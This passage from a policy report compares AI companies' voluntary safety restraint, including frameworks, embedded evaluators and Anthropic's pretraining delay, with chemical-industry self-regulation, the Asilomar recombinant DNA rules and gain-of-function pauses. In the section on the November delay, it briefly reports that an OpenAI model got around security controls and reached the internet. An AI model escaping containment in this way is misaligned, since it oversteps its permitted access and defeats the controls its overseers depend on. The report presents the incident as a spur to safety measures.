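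Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that American companies had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its line of business. Once the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were also more likely to belong, which suggests that some valued the programme mainly for its good name.

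Companies had chosen whether to join, so King and Lenox could not rule out every other difference between members and non-members. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found something similar with a longer run of data in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). Members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion study that year, they found that members had considerably fewer accidents. The difference makes sense because an explosion is very expensive for the plant's owner, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary programme may help companies do what already serves their interests, such as avoiding explosions, without making them do much for anyone else.

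By this reasoning, AI companies should be fairly reliable about preventing failures that would embarrass them or lose them customers, but less reliable about preventing harm that would fall mostly on outsiders or be hard to trace to a particular model.

### How norms catch on

This account has so far treated companies as caring about little besides costs and penalties. Political scientists who study norms, meaning shared standards of proper behaviour, give more weight to persuasion and reputation. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe a life cycle that begins when committed campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. Once enough have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly in a "cascade". Later adopters need less convincing, since many mainly want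 to be seen as respectable members of the group. Many norms never reach the tipping point, but if one completes the cycle, people take it for granted and stop arguing about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink put that point at roughly a third of the world's states, though it also matters which states they are. Some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. In their example of anti-personnel landmines, about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 signed the treaty that December. The ban changed what most armies did, but three of the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, did not sign.

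The theory concerns governments and may not carry over fully to companies, which have shareholders. It still suggests that early adopters should act from conviction and later ones more for appearances, so a practice might lose substance as it spreads. The number of adopters is also less informative in frontier AI than in world politics, because only a handful of companies are at the frontier and each is critical. If one refuses to slow down, it can undermine a pause by all the others.

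### What has spread among AI companies

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of one company's example spreading to others. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, around a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Gallagher notes that the American companies' frameworks have a common structure.

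Companies were partly imitating one another, but governments were also pushing them. Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the Seoul commitments added a deadline that made latecomers conspicuous. The deadline also led to some very thin policies. Elon Musk's xAI met it with a draft that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and took another six months to publish a fuller version. Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 but found the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain and outside checks on compliance limited. This looks like a cascade, but companies are still arguing about what the norm requires.

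Other companies also copied Anthropic's October 2024 exception for when rivals are less careful, or arrived at similar ones. In its revised framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, and would still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

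These clauses resemble the strategy in the repeated game, where each firm holds back only as long as the other does. They might even discourage a rival from abandoning restraint, since it could not expect its advantage to last. But the strategy depends on each company knowing what the others are doing. If one wrongly concludes that a rival has released a model without proper safeguards, it may relax its own. The rival may then respond to this real relaxation in kind, leaving the public with two poorly protected models instead of one.

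Embedded evaluators spread much faster than frameworks had. In September 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would give outside assessors desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and said his company would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Others were supportive but promised less. Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

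On 16 November, OpenAI announced evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four organisations had relevant expertise, but their access was narrower than Altman's words had suggested. Six people from Apollo would spend four months inside the company under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR's first task was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

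Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The article adds that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

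The publication rules are better than this might suggest. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before it can publish something it learned from an employee. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors were well chosen, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

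Anthropic's example led OpenAI to admit outsiders within about two months, without any law requiring it, but OpenAI decided for itself what "employee-like" meant. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in the company's decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results, a hopeful sign because other companies or lawmakers could copy and tighten them.

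### The response to the November delay

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has so far produced agreement but not imitation. A few hours after the announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI systems' intelligence should exceed people's. Altman said the limits would rise as safety measures improved (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and the company did not respond with a matching delay.

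OpenAI had also shown restraint of its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had already paused frontier training in August. Lotz describes a further delay in September to the training of its most powerful models, after one got around security controls and reached the internet. Altman had also raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting before Amodei's first essay appeared, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example as much as setting one. Or both may have been reacting to the same frightening events that summer, in which case their restraint is weak evidence that one company's example influences another.

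A joint pause would require the companies to agree on what to limit, and competition law may restrict even their discussions. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to slow AI down at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on a method. The game also suggests that when a company announces six weeks without pretraining, its main rival can gain by using those weeks to catch up.

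### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a frontier company adopts a responsible practice and attracts people who value it, which pressures other companies to match it. His main example is recruits, but he says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions that nobody coordinates, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is also "very real".

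To add his argument to the game, suppose that employees and customers worth 25 leave a firm that releases alone and move to the one that held back. The careful firm now gets 75 instead of 50, and the other gets 85 instead of 110. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings 90 rather than 85 if the rival holds back, and 75 rather than 70 if the rival releases. Any movement worth more than 20 has this effect. Once both firms hold back, nobody needs to move.

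Whether restraint spreads then depends on whether companies value those recruits more than the advantage of going ahead. A company gives up little by publishing a safety framework or hosting a few evaluators, so the threat of losing some good recruits may be enough to persuade it. Halting a major training run could make it fall behind its competitors. This would explain why rivals copied Anthropic's frameworks and, in a weaker form, its use of evaluators, but not its delay. Amodei's evidence does not settle how strong the effect is, because it is mostly his own recollections of what other companies did after losing candidates to Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but thinks candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, which would give the companies they turned down a false idea of its importance.

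The more serious objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race for its example to have much influence, which makes everyone go faster. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he believes the company's record justifies the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are far from adequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still raise others' standards.

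Some of the people Anthropic most needs to impress now share this objection. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company by November, and some argued that it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If researchers who care about safety stop seeing Anthropic as the careful company, they will have less reason to move there, and rivals will feel less pressure to copy it.

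A faster race also undermines cooperation in the repeated game. It lowers *d* by shortening the time in which a company could benefit from mutual restraint, and it makes being first more valuable. Whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger overall depends on how quickly its rivals would have moved without it, which nobody can observe directly. The strategy looks best if rivals would have reached the same capabilities within a few months anyway, because Anthropic then adds some useful practices while speeding up the race only a little.

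### Anthropic's share price

If investors punished restraint, other companies would have a strong reason not to copy it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares instead rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the delay on 30 November. This suggests that investors may reward caution, but a single rise in share price doesn't establish it.

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a sudden change can show how they reacted to news. Economists usually measure this reaction by estimating how the share would have moved without the news, based on months of earlier trading and the wider market's movement, and subtracting that from the actual change. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), which left only six trading days before the announcement on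 which to base an estimate. Newly listed shares also often swing by several per cent for no obvious reason.

Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, but an investor who believed them might have bought the shares for that reason alone. The 7% was measured at the opening price, set before many investors could have digested an essay of more than 4,000 words that covered proposed laws and a staff reorganisation as well as the delay.

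Even if the delay did cause the rise, investors may have liked it for several reasons. They may have thought that six weeks would cost almost nothing, or that better security would protect the company's most valuable asset. They may have expected the essay to hasten a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals. The rise would suggest that they would welcome a much longer pause only if they valued restraint for its own sake. The safest conclusion is that a short, well-explained delay did not set off an immediate sell-off.

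Customers may be less relaxed about delays. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' earlier pledges to slow down had unsettled some startups that build products on their models. Those startups can switch to another supplier if they expect its models to improve faster. Hornstein also reported that OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public. Its executives would have to explain any long pause to new investors, so they have more reason than most to study what happened to Anthropic's price. The rise may encourage them, whether or not the delay caused it.

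## How did the recombinant DNA moratorium become rules?

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, often of different species. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA found in bacteria, and put it into a bacterium, which then copied the gene each time it divided. In July 1974, some of the field's leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments of this kind until the dangers were better understood. Within two years, the US government had turned their precautions into rules that universities had to follow to receive federal research money, though Congress never passed a law on the subject.

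### From one experiment to a general halt

The first decision to hold back concerned an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and a graduate student, Janet Mertz. They wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz mentioned the plan on a summer course in 1971. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, and urged Berg to stop. Berg postponed the experiment, and later put it off indefinitely.

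Berg's decision to give up his tumour-virus experiment bound nobody else. In 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described a much easier way to join DNA from different sources, and other laboratories began asking for the materials. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted to do the same kind of experiment. Berg recalled that he was "really shocked."

By then Berg was leading a committee on the hazards for the National Academy of Sciences. Its open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself. The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the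 main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international conference early in 1975. Berg's committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together, signed the letter.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed it. It was fairly easy to keep because most research could continue and scientists knew they would meet within months to decide what came next.

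About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They had little evidence to go on, partly because the moratorium had stopped the experiments that might have provided it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them about negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day.

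The final conference statement, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), allowed most experiments to resume with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. It deferred a few, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

### How the guidelines became binding

The agreement gained official backing the next day, 28 February, when the NIH committee that Berg's group had requested held its first meeting and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Permanent guidelines, stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, followed on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) announced that they applied from that day to its own laboratories and to everyone working under its grants and contracts.

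The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures, and P3 kept air flowing inwards so that microbes could not drift out. At P4, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using microbes that survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For EK2 and EK3, scientists weakened the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and had to send NIH data on its survival.

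The guidelines specified the containment levels required for each type of experiment. These depended mainly on the source of the DNA and the microbe that received it, which an outsider could check. Each university also needed an institutional biosafety committee to oversee the work. NIH kept the power to approve certain experiments, and the guidelines banned a few others.

The rules had force because a university that broke them put its grants at risk, which gave administrators a reason to watch their own scientists. Later versions strengthened this incentive by covering all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH support for such research, no matter who paid for the experiment. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, the other main federal funders, adopted the guidelines too, so academic scientists had few other sources of funding.

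Enforcement was uneven. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were racing to clone the gene for insulin used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only when a journalist reported it months later. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with cells altered by recombinant DNA. He did not have the necessary approval and lost federal grants as a result. NIH could impose a serious penalty without going to court, but only for violations it learned about.

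### Companies that took no federal money

Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, so the guidelines did not bind them. In January 1980, NIH added a section on voluntary compliance. A company could register its biosafety committee, ask NIH to review its experiments and have its trade secrets protected. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees, according to Talbot. Universities had to get NIH's permission to grow more than 10 litres of modified bacteria at a time, and several companies also sought it, including to produce human insulin and growth hormone.

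Companies had practical reasons to cooperate. A company that ignored the accepted safety standard would have had a weak defence in court after an accident. Many company scientists had come from universities and already followed the guidelines. Cohen also said that Stanford, which had applied for a patent on the basic technique, intended to make industrial licensees follow the NIH rules. Such a licence condition could bind companies that grant conditions did not cover, though Yi sees little evidence that patenting controlled how people used the technique.

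In some places, companies also faced local law. In 1976, Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a densely populated city. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a local newspaper took up the story, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The halt lasted about six months. A review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of evidence and recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions.

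In February 1977, the council agreed by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to everybody in the city, whoever funded the work. It also set up a local committee to inspect laboratories, imposed a fine of $200 a day for violations, and let the city's health commissioner close a laboratory that broke the rules. It banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, scientists in Cambridge still needed the local committee's approval to use the lower level.

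Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that Cambridge had inadvertently repealed the ordinance in 1978, and that the city's committee had lost too many members to function. Biogen, a young biotechnology firm that wanted a laboratory near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped to bring the ordinance back when its inquiry to the city revealed the mistake. Cambridge attracted the company because, according to an internal document, the battle there "has been fought", while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities".

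Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual review of its permit, which could have shut an expensive plant at any time. The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981 that replaced the annual review with an annual inspection. Another company, the Genetics Institute, had meanwhile tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Residents objected and the city refused a permit. After a further dispute in Boston, the company moved to Cambridge in 1982. About 90 communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules by 2024. The biotechnology industry often came to promote these rules, because lenders and property developers wanted to know that a laboratory would be allowed to operate.

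A city can more easily impose conditions on companies that badly want to be there. Biogen's scientific advisers considered it essential to be near the two universities, but companies on the West Coast had more alternatives. Genentech chose an industrial district partly to avoid public demands for regulation. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville, and when Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them.

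### The failure of the federal bills

Local rules covered only a small part of the country. Early in 1977, a committee of federal agencies recommended a national law to extend the guidelines to industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, but none reached the floor of either chamber.

Edward Kennedy's Senate bill, the most ambitious, would have created an 11-member national commission, with six seats reserved for non-biologists, to set safety standards and license laboratories. Its supporters argued that NIH should not regulate research it funded. Scientific societies, organised by the biologist Harlyn Halvorson, fought the bill. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported their objections: the commission would be an unnecessary bureaucracy, non-biologists would have too much power, the penalties were too severe, and the law might be extended to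 other genetic research. Halvorson also argued that four years of experiments had produced no sign of danger.

Many of these scientists accepted the idea of some legislation and preferred a House bill that left the subject with the federal health department. But universities and environmental groups disagreed over the bill's pre-emption of local rules. Universities wanted federal rules to override stricter local ones, such as those in Cambridge, while environmental groups wanted cities and states to remain free to set stricter rules. When an amendment weakened the override, Harvard withdrew its support, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

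In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman, a congressional aide, insisted that almost everyone agreed on the main point, that the NIH guidelines should apply to all. He attributed the bills' failure to amendments about procedure and administration. Officials had also considered using an existing law on communicable diseases, but many feared that this would set a precedent for regulating other activities. Zimmerman proposed a simpler law that would last two years, with inspections and fines of $5,000 for companies, but that bill failed too. By 1978, fear of the technique was fading and a law seemed less and less urgent.

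### Were the rules eroded?

The scientists who had asked for the moratorium were among the first to change their minds. At Asilomar, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium. By April 1977, Berg and Cohen had concluded that they had greatly overstated the danger, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. That June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

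NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, lowering many containment levels and exempting the experiments it considered safest. Further changes followed about every three months, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) lists the main ones. In January 1980, NIH eased the rules for work with K-12, which accounted for about 80% of all studies, and many scientists then had to notify only their local committee. NIH lowered physical containment requirements again that November. In 1981, its advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 work.

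Scheffler notes that historians have linked the loosening to the Reagan administration's enthusiasm for deregulation. That can explain only the later steps, since Reagan took office in January 1981. Critics still had some reason to be suspicious, because commercial interest had been growing since the mid-1970s and NIH was judging the safety of research that it also wanted to succeed.

On the whole, though, this looks like planned revision. Berg and colleagues had written in 1975 that protection "should be greater at the beginning" and should change as knowledge improved. They expected to tighten the rules for some experiments and loosen them for others, and the first change, in 1976, made the rules stricter. NIH paid for experiments to test the risks. In one set, its scientists put DNA from a virus that infects mice into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice that swallowed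 the bacteria did not become infected. Critics objected that some other combinations of virus and carrier had infected a few mice when injected, but even those were far less infectious than the virus itself.

The procedure was also unusually open. Before the 1978 revision, NIH published its proposals and reasons, sent them to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The revision expanded the advisory committee from a small group, almost all scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health. It also required every local committee to include at least two people from outside the institution. NIH gave outsiders more say while loosening the rules. Anthropic, by contrast, decided alone to drop its promise to pause in 2026, and its reason was not that the danger had turned out to be smaller.

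Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA research. This supports the decision to relax the rules, but it does not prove that the early caution was foolish, because the scientists of 1974 could not have known this. Distillations reports that Berg told an interviewer in March 1977 that the halt had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

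The guidelines are still in force as a condition of NIH funding, though Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that they now place few constraints on recombinant DNA research. NIH proposed in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) to abolish the advisory committee and give up its own power to approve experiments. After objections, it kept a smaller committee, which it replaced in 2019 with one that advises on new technologies generally. Cambridge has also relaxed its rules. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), changes to the federal definitions take effect locally if the health commissioner does not act on them within 60 days.

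In 2025, NIH began a broader review of its biosafety policy. One issue is whether rules written around a technique still make sense. They cover a lot of routine laboratory work but can miss dangerous experiments that do not use recombinant DNA, including some of the work on natural viruses that prompted later pauses.

### What does Asilomar prove?

Admirers of Asilomar point out that the scientists spoke up before anyone was hurt, stopped work they wanted to do, and invited the government to supervise them. Their rules were specific enough to enforce and stayed in place until there was evidence for changing them.

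Critics focus on who attended and what they could discuss. Berg chose the participants. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should control the research, but did not invite him. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the military use of the technique. Excluding military use was a serious omission because the Soviet Union, which sent delegates to Asilomar, was then setting up a secret programme to develop biological weapons through genetic engineering.

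Commercial interests were also stronger than most participants knew. Stanford had filed its patent application in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Cohen refused to discuss it when a colleague asked him at Asilomar. Senator Kennedy's more basic complaint was that the scientists "were making public policy" and that "they were making it in private", as quoted in *Germ Line Gene Editing*.

The wish to keep Congress out is a poor explanation of the original letter, because in 1974 hardly anyone outside the field was asking for regulation. Some scientists certainly feared legislation, and the lawyers' warnings helped to produce agreement on the last day. In that respect they resembled a company that cleans up in advance to forestall a law. But the moratorium made a law more likely. A Cambridge resident, Bob Neer, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' restraint as a sign of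 real danger: "Otherwise [scientists] wouldn't accept limitations."

The critics are right that Asilomar was a narrow, private meeting and a poor model for deciding whether society wants a technology at all. It worked well as a way of making laboratories safer, but only because NIH added penalties and Cambridge extended the rules to companies and gave residents a say.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

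The scientists had several advantages, including that only a few laboratories could do the experiments at first and that their leaders knew one another. Frontier AI is roughly similar, with a handful of companies mattering most, but that may change if others catch up, as they did in biology, where thousands of laboratories were using recombinant DNA within a decade.

Biology also had a dominant funder, which AI lacks. A university biologist in 1976 could rarely afford to lose NIH funding. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, most of whom want faster progress. A government can attach safety conditions to its own contracts, but a company with plenty of private customers could afford to lose them.

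Commercial pressure was weak when the moratorium began. Scientists competed fiercely to publish first, but no company was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech until 1976. The rules were in place before large sums were at stake, so companies could plan around them. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to agree on rules while spending heavily to compete with each other. The Cambridge case is more encouraging because it suggests that companies will accept a strict rule if it is predictable and they have strong reasons to stay where it applies.

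The biologists could also define what they were regulating. A biosafety committee can look up the source of a piece of DNA. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, but an AI company has to infer what its model can do from test results. These are often ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its tests of biological knowledge.

Finally, the biologists accepted strict rules in the hope that better evidence would justify relaxing them. It mostly did, and each revision made their work easier. The rules that AI companies agree to will probably become more expensive to follow, at least for a while, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last and may need stronger safeguards.

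## What became of the pauses on gain-of-function research and of gene synthesis screening?

Gain-of-function research alters infectious agents or toxins in ways that can make them more harmful, easier to spread or able to infect new hosts, usually to learn how diseases might evolve or to prepare vaccines and treatments. The recombinant DNA guidelines have lasted for half a century, but the American rules for gain-of-function research have changed direction every few years since 2012. Over roughly the same period, gene synthesis screening, which began as a safety practice of the companies that make DNA to order, became a federal purchasing requirement, though this took 17 years and was interrupted by a change of president.

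### The flu researchers' pause

In late 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were preparing to publish research on altered bird flu viruses. A panel that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out some details. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced they would pause such experiments for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed how to handle them.

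The pause was a voluntary promise that bound only its signatories. It held, probably because the field was small and the signatories included the heads of the laboratories best able to do the work. It was meant to last sixty days, but governments needed far longer to write new rules, and it lasted about a year. In January 2013, the researchers declared that the pause had served its purpose and that work could restart in countries that had decided the conditions for it. The United States had not, so scientists there, and those abroad with American grants, had to wait. In February, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, began to review certain bird flu proposals before funding them.

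The flu researchers set an end date for their pause without saying what should replace it, whereas the biologists of 1974 asked for official guidelines in the same letter that announced their moratorium.

### A funding pause and a review panel

The next halt came from the government. In the summer of 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus made laboratory safety a political issue. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on flu and on SARS and MERS, two dangerous coronaviruses. It also asked everyone doing such work, regardless of who funded it, to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that the halt had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted 10 of them.

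NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when HHS adopted a review process. If an NIH institute wanted to fund a project likely to create an especially dangerous pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to an HHS panel for advice, but the institute made the final decision. The process had no end date, but it applied only to research that HHS paid for.

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a broader policy that merged this review with older rules on research that could be misused and extended it to all federal funders. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, which gave universities a year to prepare. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy.

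### The ban of July 2026

They took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if the work could also do serious harm to society. Earlier policies relied on lists of pathogens, but this one covers any biological agent. If a project could lead to one of the seven outcomes, a new review body must examine it before an agency can fund it.

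A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research may lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The scientist's university may face the same penalties. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work.

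The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. For the guidance, one passage of the policy allows 120 days, which ended in mid-November 2026, and another allows 180 days, which end in mid-January 2027. The 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 were still on hold, according to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of them concerned tuberculosis.

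### Why the question kept coming back

The most persistent problem has been defining gain-of-function research. Each American policy since 2014 has depended on predicting the result of an experiment, and the scientist who wants to do the experiment usually makes the first prediction. For example, NIH gave grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016, NIH staff decided that the proposed work fell outside the funding pause. Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute that awarded the grant, told the Senate in May 2021 that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at Wuhan. Three years later, Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told a House committee that the answer depended on the definition, and that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense of the term.

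This is erosion by reinterpretation, in which the people who apply a restraint decide, one case at a time, that it does not apply. OpenAI reasoned similarly in February 2026, when it read the safeguards in its own framework as applying only to models with an additional ability.

Critics then tend to demand a wider definition, which covers too much. Scientists quoted by Huxiu questioned why tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, should dominate a list of suspended projects. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the July policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Its wording allows for both, because research is only "dangerous" if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote requires assessors to weigh these against possible benefits for medicine. Assessors must therefore make much the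 same judgement under the ban as under the policies it replaced.

Critics also distrusted the people making that judgement. Under the 2017 process, the institutes that funded research chose which proposals to refer to the HHS panel, which had reviewed only three projects by 2021. Outsiders could not tell whether very little research met the definition or the institutes were referring too little of it, because HHS kept the panel's membership secret and published little about its reasoning.

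The July 2026 policy fixes some of this. The new review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern. But the funding agencies set the body up, and it still only makes recommendations to them. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, reintroduced in 2025, would instead create an independent board and bar agencies from funding high-risk research without the board's approval.

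Neither the policy nor Paul's bill would stop privately funded research. In 2022, NIH complained that Boston University had not consulted it about an experiment on the Covid-19 virus, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself. Under the July policy, an institution that takes federal life sciences money must report such work each year, even when the money for it comes from elsewhere. An institution that takes none is "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and may find it harder to get federal money later if it does not. The U.S. government concedes in a footnote that stopping all dangerous research would take further legislation. In 2023, Florida's legislature banned research in the state that is likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever pays for it.

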